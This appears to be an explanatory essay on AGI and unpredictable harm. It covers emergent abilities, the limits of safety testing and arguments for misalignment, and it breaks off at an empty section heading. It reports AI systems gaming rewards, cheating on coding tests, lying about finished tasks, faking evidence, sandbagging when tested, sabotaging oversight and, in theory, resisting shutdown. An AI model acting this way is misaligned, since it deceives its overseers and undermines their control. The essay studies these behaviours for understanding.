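# Artificial general intelligence and unpredictable damage: the arguments, the expert disagreement and the policy choices

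## What "AGI" and "unpredictable damage" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds capable humans across most kinds of intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build one. Some researchers, officials and AGI developers argue that such a system could do serious harm of a kind that nobody can specify beforehand. Governments therefore have to decide what to prepare for when some of the people building the technology say they cannot foresee its effects.

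The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, concludes that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and cannot give firm, quantified assurances that it will not behave harmfully (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave its citizens exposed to harm. The severity of this dilemma depends a good deal on what "AGI" and "unpredictable" mean, and people on all sides use both words loosely.

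### Three definitions of AGI

Definitions of AGI vary so much that two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Three definitions, ordered from easiest to hardest to meet, illustrate the range.

The easiest to meet began as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question that the forecasting website opened in January 2020. In the early wording, a single system has to pass four tests:

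- hold a conversation well enough to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a human;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns a reader can resolve only with common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms on less than 100 hours of play.

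A combination of four specialised programs would not count, because the system must be unified enough to explain, for instance, how it reached an exam answer. Metaculus later retitled the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), so the tests it originally used for AGI now define a weaker standard.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set a higher bar in its 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The standard is paid work, done largely without supervision. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and it is unclear whether physical work such as plumbing counts. OpenAI has since relied less on the term. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes new principles from the chief executive, Sam Altman, that deal more with present problems and less with a future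 AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts, practised forecasters and the public, uses the strictest of the three definitions. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile human professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. A system that falls short in even one of these occupations doesn't qualify. Running the system must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

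A system could pass all four Metaculus tests and still fail the institute's definition. Suppose a firm uses it as an insolvency accountant. It can talk plausibly to creditors and do the arithmetic, but the job runs for months, and the accountant has to notice that a ledger is missing, press a reluctant director for it, and remember in June why she distrusted a figure in March. None of the four tests involves work of that length. If the system loses track of the work after a day, it does worse than a mediocre accountant, let alone one who outperforms nine in ten of her colleagues, and it fails the definition on that occupation alone. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours similarly argued in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that a system could satisfy a harder Metaculus question, which also involves robotics, and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

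### Why preparation does not depend on a date

Governments can address unpredictable damage without first settling what AGI is or when it will arrive. General-purpose AI can already do many different tasks, including tasks its developer did not plan for, and this breadth makes the harm hard to specify. An engineer can list the ways a chess program might fail, because all of them happen on a chessboard, but nobody can write such a list for a system that drafts contracts, writes code and answers medical questions, because people keep using it for new tasks.

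Jim Mitre, who directs work on global risks at RAND, an American research organisation, has said that people's creativity in finding new uses for the technology struck him more than any single breakthrough. He and his colleague Joel Predd wrote a paper on the national security problems AGI would raise. They declined to guess whether it would come in a few years, in a few decades or never. They argue for preparing because the consequences would be large if it did come, which is sensible while expert forecasts still range over decades.

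A sceptic can fairly reply that breadth explains why harms are hard to list but doesn't show that they would be grave. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. The more extreme parts of the argument therefore depend on more capable systems, and a government that spent heavily thirty years too early would waste a lot of money. When such systems arrive matters for how much to spend and how soon, but much less for whether a government should expect surprises at all.

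### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk, where people know the possible outcomes and can measure their probabilities, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for measuring them. A motor insurer faces risk. It cannot tell which drivers will crash this year, but it knows from past policies roughly how many will, and sets the premium accordingly. Someone who opens the first restaurant in a remote village faces uncertainty, because she can list the possible outcomes but has no record of similar restaurants from which to work out the odds.

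Deep uncertainty is a worse position, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the possible outcomes. Parents face it when they choose a school for a four-year-old with her working life in mind. They may disagree about whether the world will need many lawyers in 2050, and the job she ends up doing may not exist yet.

Harms from AI fall into all three categories. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient notes can check a thousand summaries, count the mistakes and treat the error rate as a risk. Fraud using AI-generated content is closer to Knight's uncertainty, because Bengio and colleagues found ample documentation that it happens but little systematic data on how common or severe it is. Loss of human control over AI is a case of deep uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find it implausible while others think human extinction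 is a plausible result, and they call its likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous".

Officials tend to call all of these cases "risks", which obscures the difference between them. The report's glossary defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. An insurer can multiply the two to get a useful figure, but there is no agreed probability for loss of control. This is one reason some people turn to rules that don't require one, such as the precautionary principle (that lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay measures against it).

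### What a system can do, what it will do, and what follows

The word "unpredictable" also does not distinguish between three things that people may not know about an AI system: its abilities, its behaviour and the consequences of its actions.

A model's abilities are uncertain because developers do not program them directly. They train the model on a very large amount of data and then test it to find out what it can do, and some abilities appear unexpectedly. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers had not shown that the models could do this.

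How a model behaves is a separate matter from what it is capable of. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is an example. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also found it good at producing whatever an automated grader would score highly, which may differ from what the user meant. This is one newsletter writer's view, but Altman also conceded at the release that OpenAI had more to do to make the new models "nice to work with".

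An AI system can have consequences that nobody expected even when it does exactly what its makers intended. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who began using AI to help detect tumours. Three months later, the clinicians' ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by 6%. Bengio and colleagues want more research before anyone relies on such findings, and this is a single study. The drop came from how people adapted to a useful tool that had not malfunctioned, so no test of the tool alone could have revealed it.

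Distinguishing the three is useful because each calls for different work. Testing bears on abilities, training and monitoring bear on behaviour, and limits on where a system runs and what it is allowed to access bear on consequences. Knowledge of one can also make up for ignorance of another. According to the report, a loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system enough access to do damage. If a regulator could be sure that a system was unable to evade its overseers, whether it would try would matter far less. Deliberate misuse requires less of the system, because a criminal supplies the harmful intention himself and needs only the system's ability and a way around its refusals.

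### Other terms in the debate

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, running code or acting on other computer systems. An agent can send an email that a chatbot would only draft for a person to send, which gives people less chance to catch a mistake before it does harm.

Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. A misaligned system need not be malicious or conscious. Developers and users can want different things, so it helps to ask whose intentions a writer means. Loss of control is when AI systems act outside human control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. A rude chatbot that its owner can switch off is therefore not an example. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an active form, in which systems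 undermine human oversight, from a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Noam Brown of OpenAI claimed that it surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains", which is a much smaller claim, even if true. Recursive self-improvement means AI building more capable AI, which then builds the next, and it is "full" when no human takes part. It matters to the argument because it could leave people less time to notice a problem and respond.

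### The technology and the politics in late 2026

By late 2026 the leading systems were strong, uneven and in growing use. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimates the length of software task, in expert human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In May 2026 its estimate for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was 3 hours and 6 minutes, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted, while the best figure weeks earlier had been 1.5 hours. Newer models have come out since, and the measure covers only software tasks. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis reported on a broader test of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering, which fits poorly with any definition of AGI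 that requires ability at every task. *The demand for frontier intelligence*, OpenAI's study of its own business customers, found that weekly requests to frontier models per active user rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, compared with 1.4-fold for requests of all kinds.

Governments began to pay serious attention to the subject on 30 May 2023, when hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence holds that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The researcher David Krueger had proposed the one-sentence form to draw wide agreement. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics such as the researcher Timnit Gebru objected that some of the people warning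 of the danger had invested billions in the companies concerned, and others, including Human Rights Watch, wanted attention on harms already happening. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, replied that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". That November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and India. In a 2025 speech quoted in RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, recalled that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations.

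## Why a system's abilities are hard to know in advance

Before a company trains a large language model, it can forecast quite well how accurately the model will predict text, but it is much harder to forecast what the model will be able to do for its users. Language models learn by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and researchers call the average size of the prediction errors the loss. As developers add computing power, data and model size in the right proportions, the loss falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law.

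Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, based a policy argument on this contrast. Their clearest example is three-digit addition. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, got less than 1% of these sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. Anyone who tested only the small versions would have concluded that such models can't add. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, compared overall performance to a seasonal average and a single ability to the weather on a given day. Addition makes up a tiny share of the text that a model learns to predict, so a model can get much better at it while its average error barely changes.

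A single model's training can also include sudden improvements that disappear in an average over all the data. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) finds many of them by splitting the overall loss curve into separate curves. The more their timing varies, the harder each one is to see in the average. A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a model is learning smoothly.

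Ganguli and colleagues expected the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities to shape the industry. A company that can predict the loss can work out what resources it needs and be fairly confident of getting a better model, which makes the investment less risky, but it still can't tell which abilities it is paying for. Even after training, some abilities stay unknown until somebody happens to ask for them. When the makers of the game *AI Dungeon* adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, players discovered that the right inputs would get it to discuss any topic.

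### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. Their examples include unscrambling the letters of a word and answering questions in Persian. In each case, performance stayed near chance as models grew, then rose well above it.

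One of their cases shows that experts can misread a model's failure. A benchmark called Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its architecture or the way they had trained it might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance through greater scale, without the major changes they had proposed. Its training used about five times as much computation as that of the largest models that had failed.

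In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer earns credit only if all 30 of its steps are right. If the model gets each step right independently with probability p, the chance of a perfect answer is p³⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps in 30 | Chance that all 30 are right |
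|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 97% | 0.9 | 40% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |

The number of mistakes falls steadily from one row to the next, while the all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. On 200 questions, a model that gets 80% of its steps right will most likely produce no perfect answer and so score zero, the same as a model that has learned nothing.

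Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump became a gradual climb. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a mark only if the model ranks the correct option highest. Finally, they deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image models that were improving smoothly by scoring them with similarly strict rules.

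Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks, the loss improved while the scores were still flat, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

The word "mirage" can mislead, though, because many harms are all-or-nothing too. Someone who uses an AI agent to steal from a company may need it to find a way in, obtain a password, reach the payments system and move the money without setting off an alarm. If the theft takes 30 steps, an agent that completes only 27 steals nothing. The company's risk therefore depends on the figures in the last column, where a fall in the error rate per step from 10% to 3% raises the chance of success from about 4% to about 40%. Theft could become likely even at the higher error rate, because a thief who can make 20 separate attempts unnoticed, each with a 4% chance, has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

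The reply is useful because a regulator who had measured the accuracy of each step could have predicted this jump. But she would need to know the steps. In an addition problem, these are the digits of the answer, whereas nobody has such a list for a crime that no one has yet attempted with AI. The calculation also treats mistakes as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is untrue of real models. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do better than the table suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues add that their paper does not rule out genuine emergent abilities.

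### What later research found

Better scoring has not made abilities predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, a group that included all three critics of emergence, examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They began with the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer when it is free to write anything, then tracked each step in converting that probability into a final score. On one benchmark of science questions, the starting probability rose closely in line with training computation for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when the researchers weighed the correct answer against the wrong options, and fell further when they marked each answer simply right or wrong.

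The wrong options make scores on multiple-choice tests hard to predict. A larger model may give the correct option more probability than a smaller model did, but give a wrong option even more, and so miss a question that the smaller model got right. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of both the correct and the wrong options. A continuous score, which gives credit based on the probability of the correct option, did not restore predictability.

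Some thresholds remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that models began to improve on two exam-style benchmarks only after their loss had dropped below a certain level, and that this threshold remained under two continuous scores.

Chance also affects which abilities a model gains. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of different sizes to add long numbers. At each size they changed only the random seed, which determines a model's starting values and the order of its data. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers and others could not. The researchers also reset part of a small language model and retrained it 80 times on the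 same mixture of text. Some copies learned to answer multiple-choice questions, while others scored close to zero. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size might have seen a sudden leap. The split between successes and failures remained when answers were scored on a continuous scale instead of being marked right or wrong.

These models were small or partly reset, because training hundreds of large ones would cost too much. Frontier models may not fall into such distinct groups. If they do, a company that trains its largest model once learns only how that one training run turned out.

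Forecasts based on the loss work for some tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them (39%). On the rest, it jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. Small differences in method could change the result. For example, scores on a common-sense quiz went up and down in one study but improved steadily in another that set up the quiz differently. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may eventually solve the problem, much as training neural networks went from notoriously difficult to routine. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which proposes one such technique, still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

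*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a preprint, makes the most optimistic recent claim. It reports advance warnings of new abilities in its own experiments, with a controlled rate of false alarms. It also explains why the method may not transfer to frontier models. The forecasts depend on knowing an earlier change inside the model that signals the ability is coming, and researchers don't know of one for most of the abilities that worry people. Measuring the false alarm rate also requires training runs in which the ability never appears, which a developer with a single run doesn't have.

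*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, seems right to conclude that the choice of scoring explains only some of the reported jumps, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores and in the internal workings of models during training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier survey, reached a similar conclusion.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

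Developers test their models after building them, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn developers' voluntary safety practices into legal duties. Testing could replace forecasting, but test scores can be a poor guide to what a model does in use, either overstating or understating its abilities.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as success. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, contrast general-purpose models with older tools built for one job. A face-matching program is either right or wrong about whether two photographs show the same person, so a police force can count its errors. A general-purpose model's summary of a witness statement may mislead even if every sentence is accurate, perhaps because it omits the witness's remark that it was dark. Even in computer programming, where marking ought to be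 easy, a 2025 study they cite found that AI-written code often passed automatic checks but was unfit for use.

Testers can also underestimate a model because they haven't found the best way to use it. Wei and colleagues describe chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters, so a tester who had tried it on small models would have had reason to dismiss it. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that a growing share of the gains has since come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power while it answers. A model's abilities can therefore grow after its safety tests are over.

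A model's abilities also depend on the software around it. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle-like tests for AI, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 test. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that included features OpenAI had designed to help it manage what it had seen so far. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models, but the higher one is probably more useful to a regulator who wants to know what a determined user could achieve. Differences in software also make forecasting harder. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) tried to predict how well agents would do with good supporting software, but had to draw on results that used very different software and techniques.

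Tests can also run out of hard questions. METR's main measure is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. To find that length, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail at, and in May 2026 it warned that its existing tasks could not support reliable estimates above 16 hours. For a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the results, and it did not regard them as robust. The lowest is about a day and a half of work and the highest is nearly seven working weeks, so an employer could not use them to decide whether to leave the model alone with a month-long project.

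Longer tasks would help, but they take a lot of expert time to prepare. Timing a single 270-hour task would occupy an expert for most of two months, and METR would need many such tasks to get a stable estimate. Developers might well release a stronger model before the tasks were ready.

The most awkward problem for safety testing is that a model may recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while the tests lasted. Its engineers had to write that software, but a language model might learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. They warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. A loophole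 can also inflate a score, if a model earns marks for a task it hasn't really done.

By July 2026 this had become a practical concern for testers. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities and behaviour that undermine human control as a major challenge to safety testing. It calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested and may understate what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. It also notes that developers increasingly use AI systems to carry out safety evaluations, so people may struggle to verify the results. Why a model would behave differently under observation is a question more about its motives, if that is the right word, than its abilities, but such behaviour makes its abilities harder to measure, because a model that gets a low score may still be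 able to do the task.

### What a clean test can prove

Even if a test is realistic, the model behaves as it would in normal use, and the testers notice every failure, a perfect result proves less than one might expect.

If a system has a true chance p of failing each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When n is large, this chance falls to 5% at a value of p very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call that value of p the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and they call the 3/n shortcut the rule of three.

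Ten thousand clean trials give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. That may be good enough for a hospital that will use a model a few thousand times to summarise notes, but it is much less reassuring for a system in general use. The *International AI Safety Report* put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more, so a popular system could easily reach a billion uses soon after release. At a failure rate of 0.03%, a billion uses would include 300,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Testers would need three billion clean trials to bring the upper bound down to one failure per billion uses.

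If a model fails in all 100 attempts to produce working instructions for a dangerous task, its success rate could still be as high as 3%. That rate might be enough for someone with time to check the results.

Often the trials are not independent. If testers write 100 scenarios and make 100 versions of each by changing names and wording, they have 10,000 trials. But if the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, these amount to only 100 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.03% to 3%, which would allow 30 million failures in a billion uses. Real tests usually fall somewhere between these extremes, and it is hard to know where.

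The bound also covers only the conditions of the test. It no longer applies in the same way if the developer connects the model to a payment system, or if people use it in languages that the testers did not try. Criminals are a particular problem because they don't choose their requests at random. They keep trying until one gets past the safeguards, and can then share it, so a failure that ordinary users would meet once in a million uses may become routine. Evaluation awareness is the most damaging change, because the model's behaviour then depends on whether it is being tested. More trials of the same kind would shrink the calculated bound but would not make it more relevant to real use.

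### The case for trusting the trend

Although particular abilities are hard to predict, AI systems as a whole have improved at a fairly regular pace. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale of ability, so progress can be tracked even as the best models outgrow individual tests. On this scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A simple extension of the trend gives a further 1.8 units over three years, twice the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

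A model's loss, which is its average prediction error, may also be informative about its abilities. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss end up with the same abilities, even when nobody could have said beforehand what those abilities would be. Lourie and colleagues agree that the link is surprisingly close, but found that it is far from absolute. Where it does hold, it helps the companies that follow more than the one that leads, because they can look at what an earlier model with the same loss does, and the first company to reach that loss has no such model to look at.

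Governments can use regular trends to plan even when they can't predict individual cases. A health service, for example, sets its winter budget by expected demand without knowing who will fall ill. A government could use the overall trend in AI abilities to decide how many testers to hire, when it will need harder tests and how often to review its rules. Waiting until researchers can predict each ability separately would waste this information.

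This is persuasive as a way to plan for the pace of progress, provided nobody treats the trend as a law. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that progress could slow if computing power grows more slowly. It also suggests that the trend may already have changed, because every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, a newer kind that works through a problem at length before answering.

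A trend in overall ability is less useful for deciding which danger to prepare for. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that new AI abilities in cybersecurity abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A government watching only the overall trend would have expected better models, but would not have known that finding vulnerabilities was about to become so much easier. Such a jump can help defenders as much as attackers, since both can use the discoveries, but defenders benefit only if they have enough people to fix the flaws before someone else exploits them.

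## Why a system may act against its developers' intentions

A developer that knew everything its model was able to do would still need to know what the model would do in practice. Researchers who worry about misalignment do not usually imagine that someone will build a malicious machine on purpose. They argue that ordinary training could produce a system that works against its developers, and their argument has four premises:

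1. Training rewards a measurable stand-in for what developers want.
2. What a model learns in training can carry over to new situations in ways that nobody intended.
3. Many different goals give a system a reason to gain access and resources and to avoid interruption.
4. Developers cannot yet read a model's aims reliably from its internal workings.

The evidence is strongest for the premise about training and weakest for the one about access and resources, which is still mostly theoretical.

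### Training rewards a stand-in for what developers want

Developers train current models partly by trial and error, using a method called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an old example of this going wrong in a boat-racing game. The agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly, because that earned rewards, and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task.

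Developers often score a coding model by running its finished program against hidden tests. The model can pass them by fixing the program, or sometimes by finding a copy of the answer, and it gets the same reward either way.

Training on hard tasks is more likely to teach a model to cheat, because cheats make up a larger share of the attempts that earn a reward. Suppose a model works honestly in 99% of its attempts and cheats in 1%, and half of its cheats succeed. On an easy task, where honest work succeeds 90% of the time, cheats make up about 0.6% of the rewarded attempts. On a hard task, where honest work succeeds 1% of the time, they make up about a third. If the task is impossible to do honestly, every rewarded attempt is a cheat, so the training reinforces only cheating.

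A small study fits this pattern. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models from six companies 20 difficult programming tasks in a test environment cleared of anything that would reveal the answers. Nearly every model searched for the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui thinks the models learned to do this in training environments that did leak answers. The study counts some possibly innocent behaviour as cheating, such as listing the software installed on the machine.

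When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Its estimates of the length of task the model could complete ranged widely, depending on whether it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures or successes. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR had earlier found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks. One agent faked a screenshot of a web app as proof that it had finished the job. Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, cites OpenAI's figures showing that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% and 10% for the two models before it.

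A sceptic might blame much of this on poor instructions. A contractor told only to "make the tests pass" may do only that, and METR agrees that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Developers can also improve the scoring. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task or stopping safely. Such changes should help, but even a better score only approximates what developers want. A grader that cannot distinguish honest work from dishonest work that looks honest will reward both.

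### What a model learns can carry over in unintended ways

A model that cheats only on coding tests is a minor problem for its developer, but training on one kind of bad behaviour would be a bigger problem if it changed how the model behaved elsewhere.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports an example of this. The researchers fine-tuned, or further trained, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a set of eight questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. At times the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Another version, trained on examples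 in which the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, did not show the effect. This suggests that the effect depended on the assistant appearing to harm someone who trusted it, and not on the flawed code alone.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, and found broad misalignment each time. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score and no bad examples to copy.

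The result closest to everyday training was milder. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, but they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight. Human-written data, as opposed to model-generated data, caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent.

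Wang and colleagues also found that further training on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused, at least on their tests.

Later work suggests the cure is less complete than it seemed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7% when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

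They got a larger effect by mixing insecure code with harmless conversations. Even when the code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when the researchers asked it to answer the same questions in a format that resembled code. They also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless examples, far more than Wang and colleagues had needed. These models also passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled code.

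A company that tested only the standard questions would have concluded that it had solved the problem. To find out otherwise, it would have had to guess which cue to try, and a real training set contains many possible cues besides fish. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. But they found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict its scores on individual questions afterwards, so the pattern isn't random.

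These experiments are artificial, as Dubiński and colleagues say of their own. No developer deliberately trains a model on thousands of poisoned recipes. The remedies that team studied reduced misbehaviour even when the cue was present. Carry-over also makes language models useful, because people constantly ask them to do things that their training did not cover. The experiments show that carry-over can produce harmful behaviour that the standard tests miss, but not how often this happens in normal development.

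### Why many goals might lead to the same behaviour

A system can give bad financial advice without gathering power or resisting its operators, so the argument for loss of control also needs a reason why a system would do either. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered one in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Researchers now call the idea instrumental convergence.

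One argument is that some things help with almost any goal, including money, computing power, passwords and continuing to run. A system that plans well enough will find that these raise its chance of success, so it will tend to pursue them even if nobody gave it a desire for them. For example, a system that manages a chain of launderettes and one that designs vaccines would both have a reason to avoid being switched off, because neither could finish its work afterwards.

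The incentive to prevent interruption grows as developers give agents longer jobs. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that an operator will stop the system. On a job that lasts an hour, the chance of interruption is about 0.04%, so there is almost nothing to gain from preventing it. On a job that lasts 30 days, the chance is 26%. A system whose only goal was to finish that job would prevent the interruption if the loss from doing so were less than 26% of the value it assigned to finishing.

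Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, rejects this view. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a drive for self-preservation or dominance. People and other animals have such drives because evolution favoured ancestors that had them. AI systems did not evolve that way, so, they argued, there is no reason to expect the same drives unless someone builds them in. LeCun has also argued that engineers can build safeguards into a system's objective, as they build safety features into other machines.

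The evolutionary point is a good reply to anyone who assumes that an intelligent machine must be ambitious. It is weaker against Omohundro and Bostrom, who don't rely on instinct. They argue that a system would protect itself as a means to some other end, just as a person with no love of money may still save for a house.

LeCun's point about safeguards is more serious. In the calculation above, a large enough penalty for resisting interruption would remove the incentive to resist. Omohundro expected these tendencies only where designers had not explicitly counteracted them, so he and LeCun disagree mainly about how hard it is to counteract them. If engineers could write the penalty directly into a model, LeCun would have a much stronger argument. At present they have to train it in, using scores that are only a proxy for what they want, and hope the training carries over to situations they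 did not test. Instrumental convergence also assumes that a system pursues a goal consistently over time, and it is unclear how well current models fit that description.

### What developers can learn from looking inside a model

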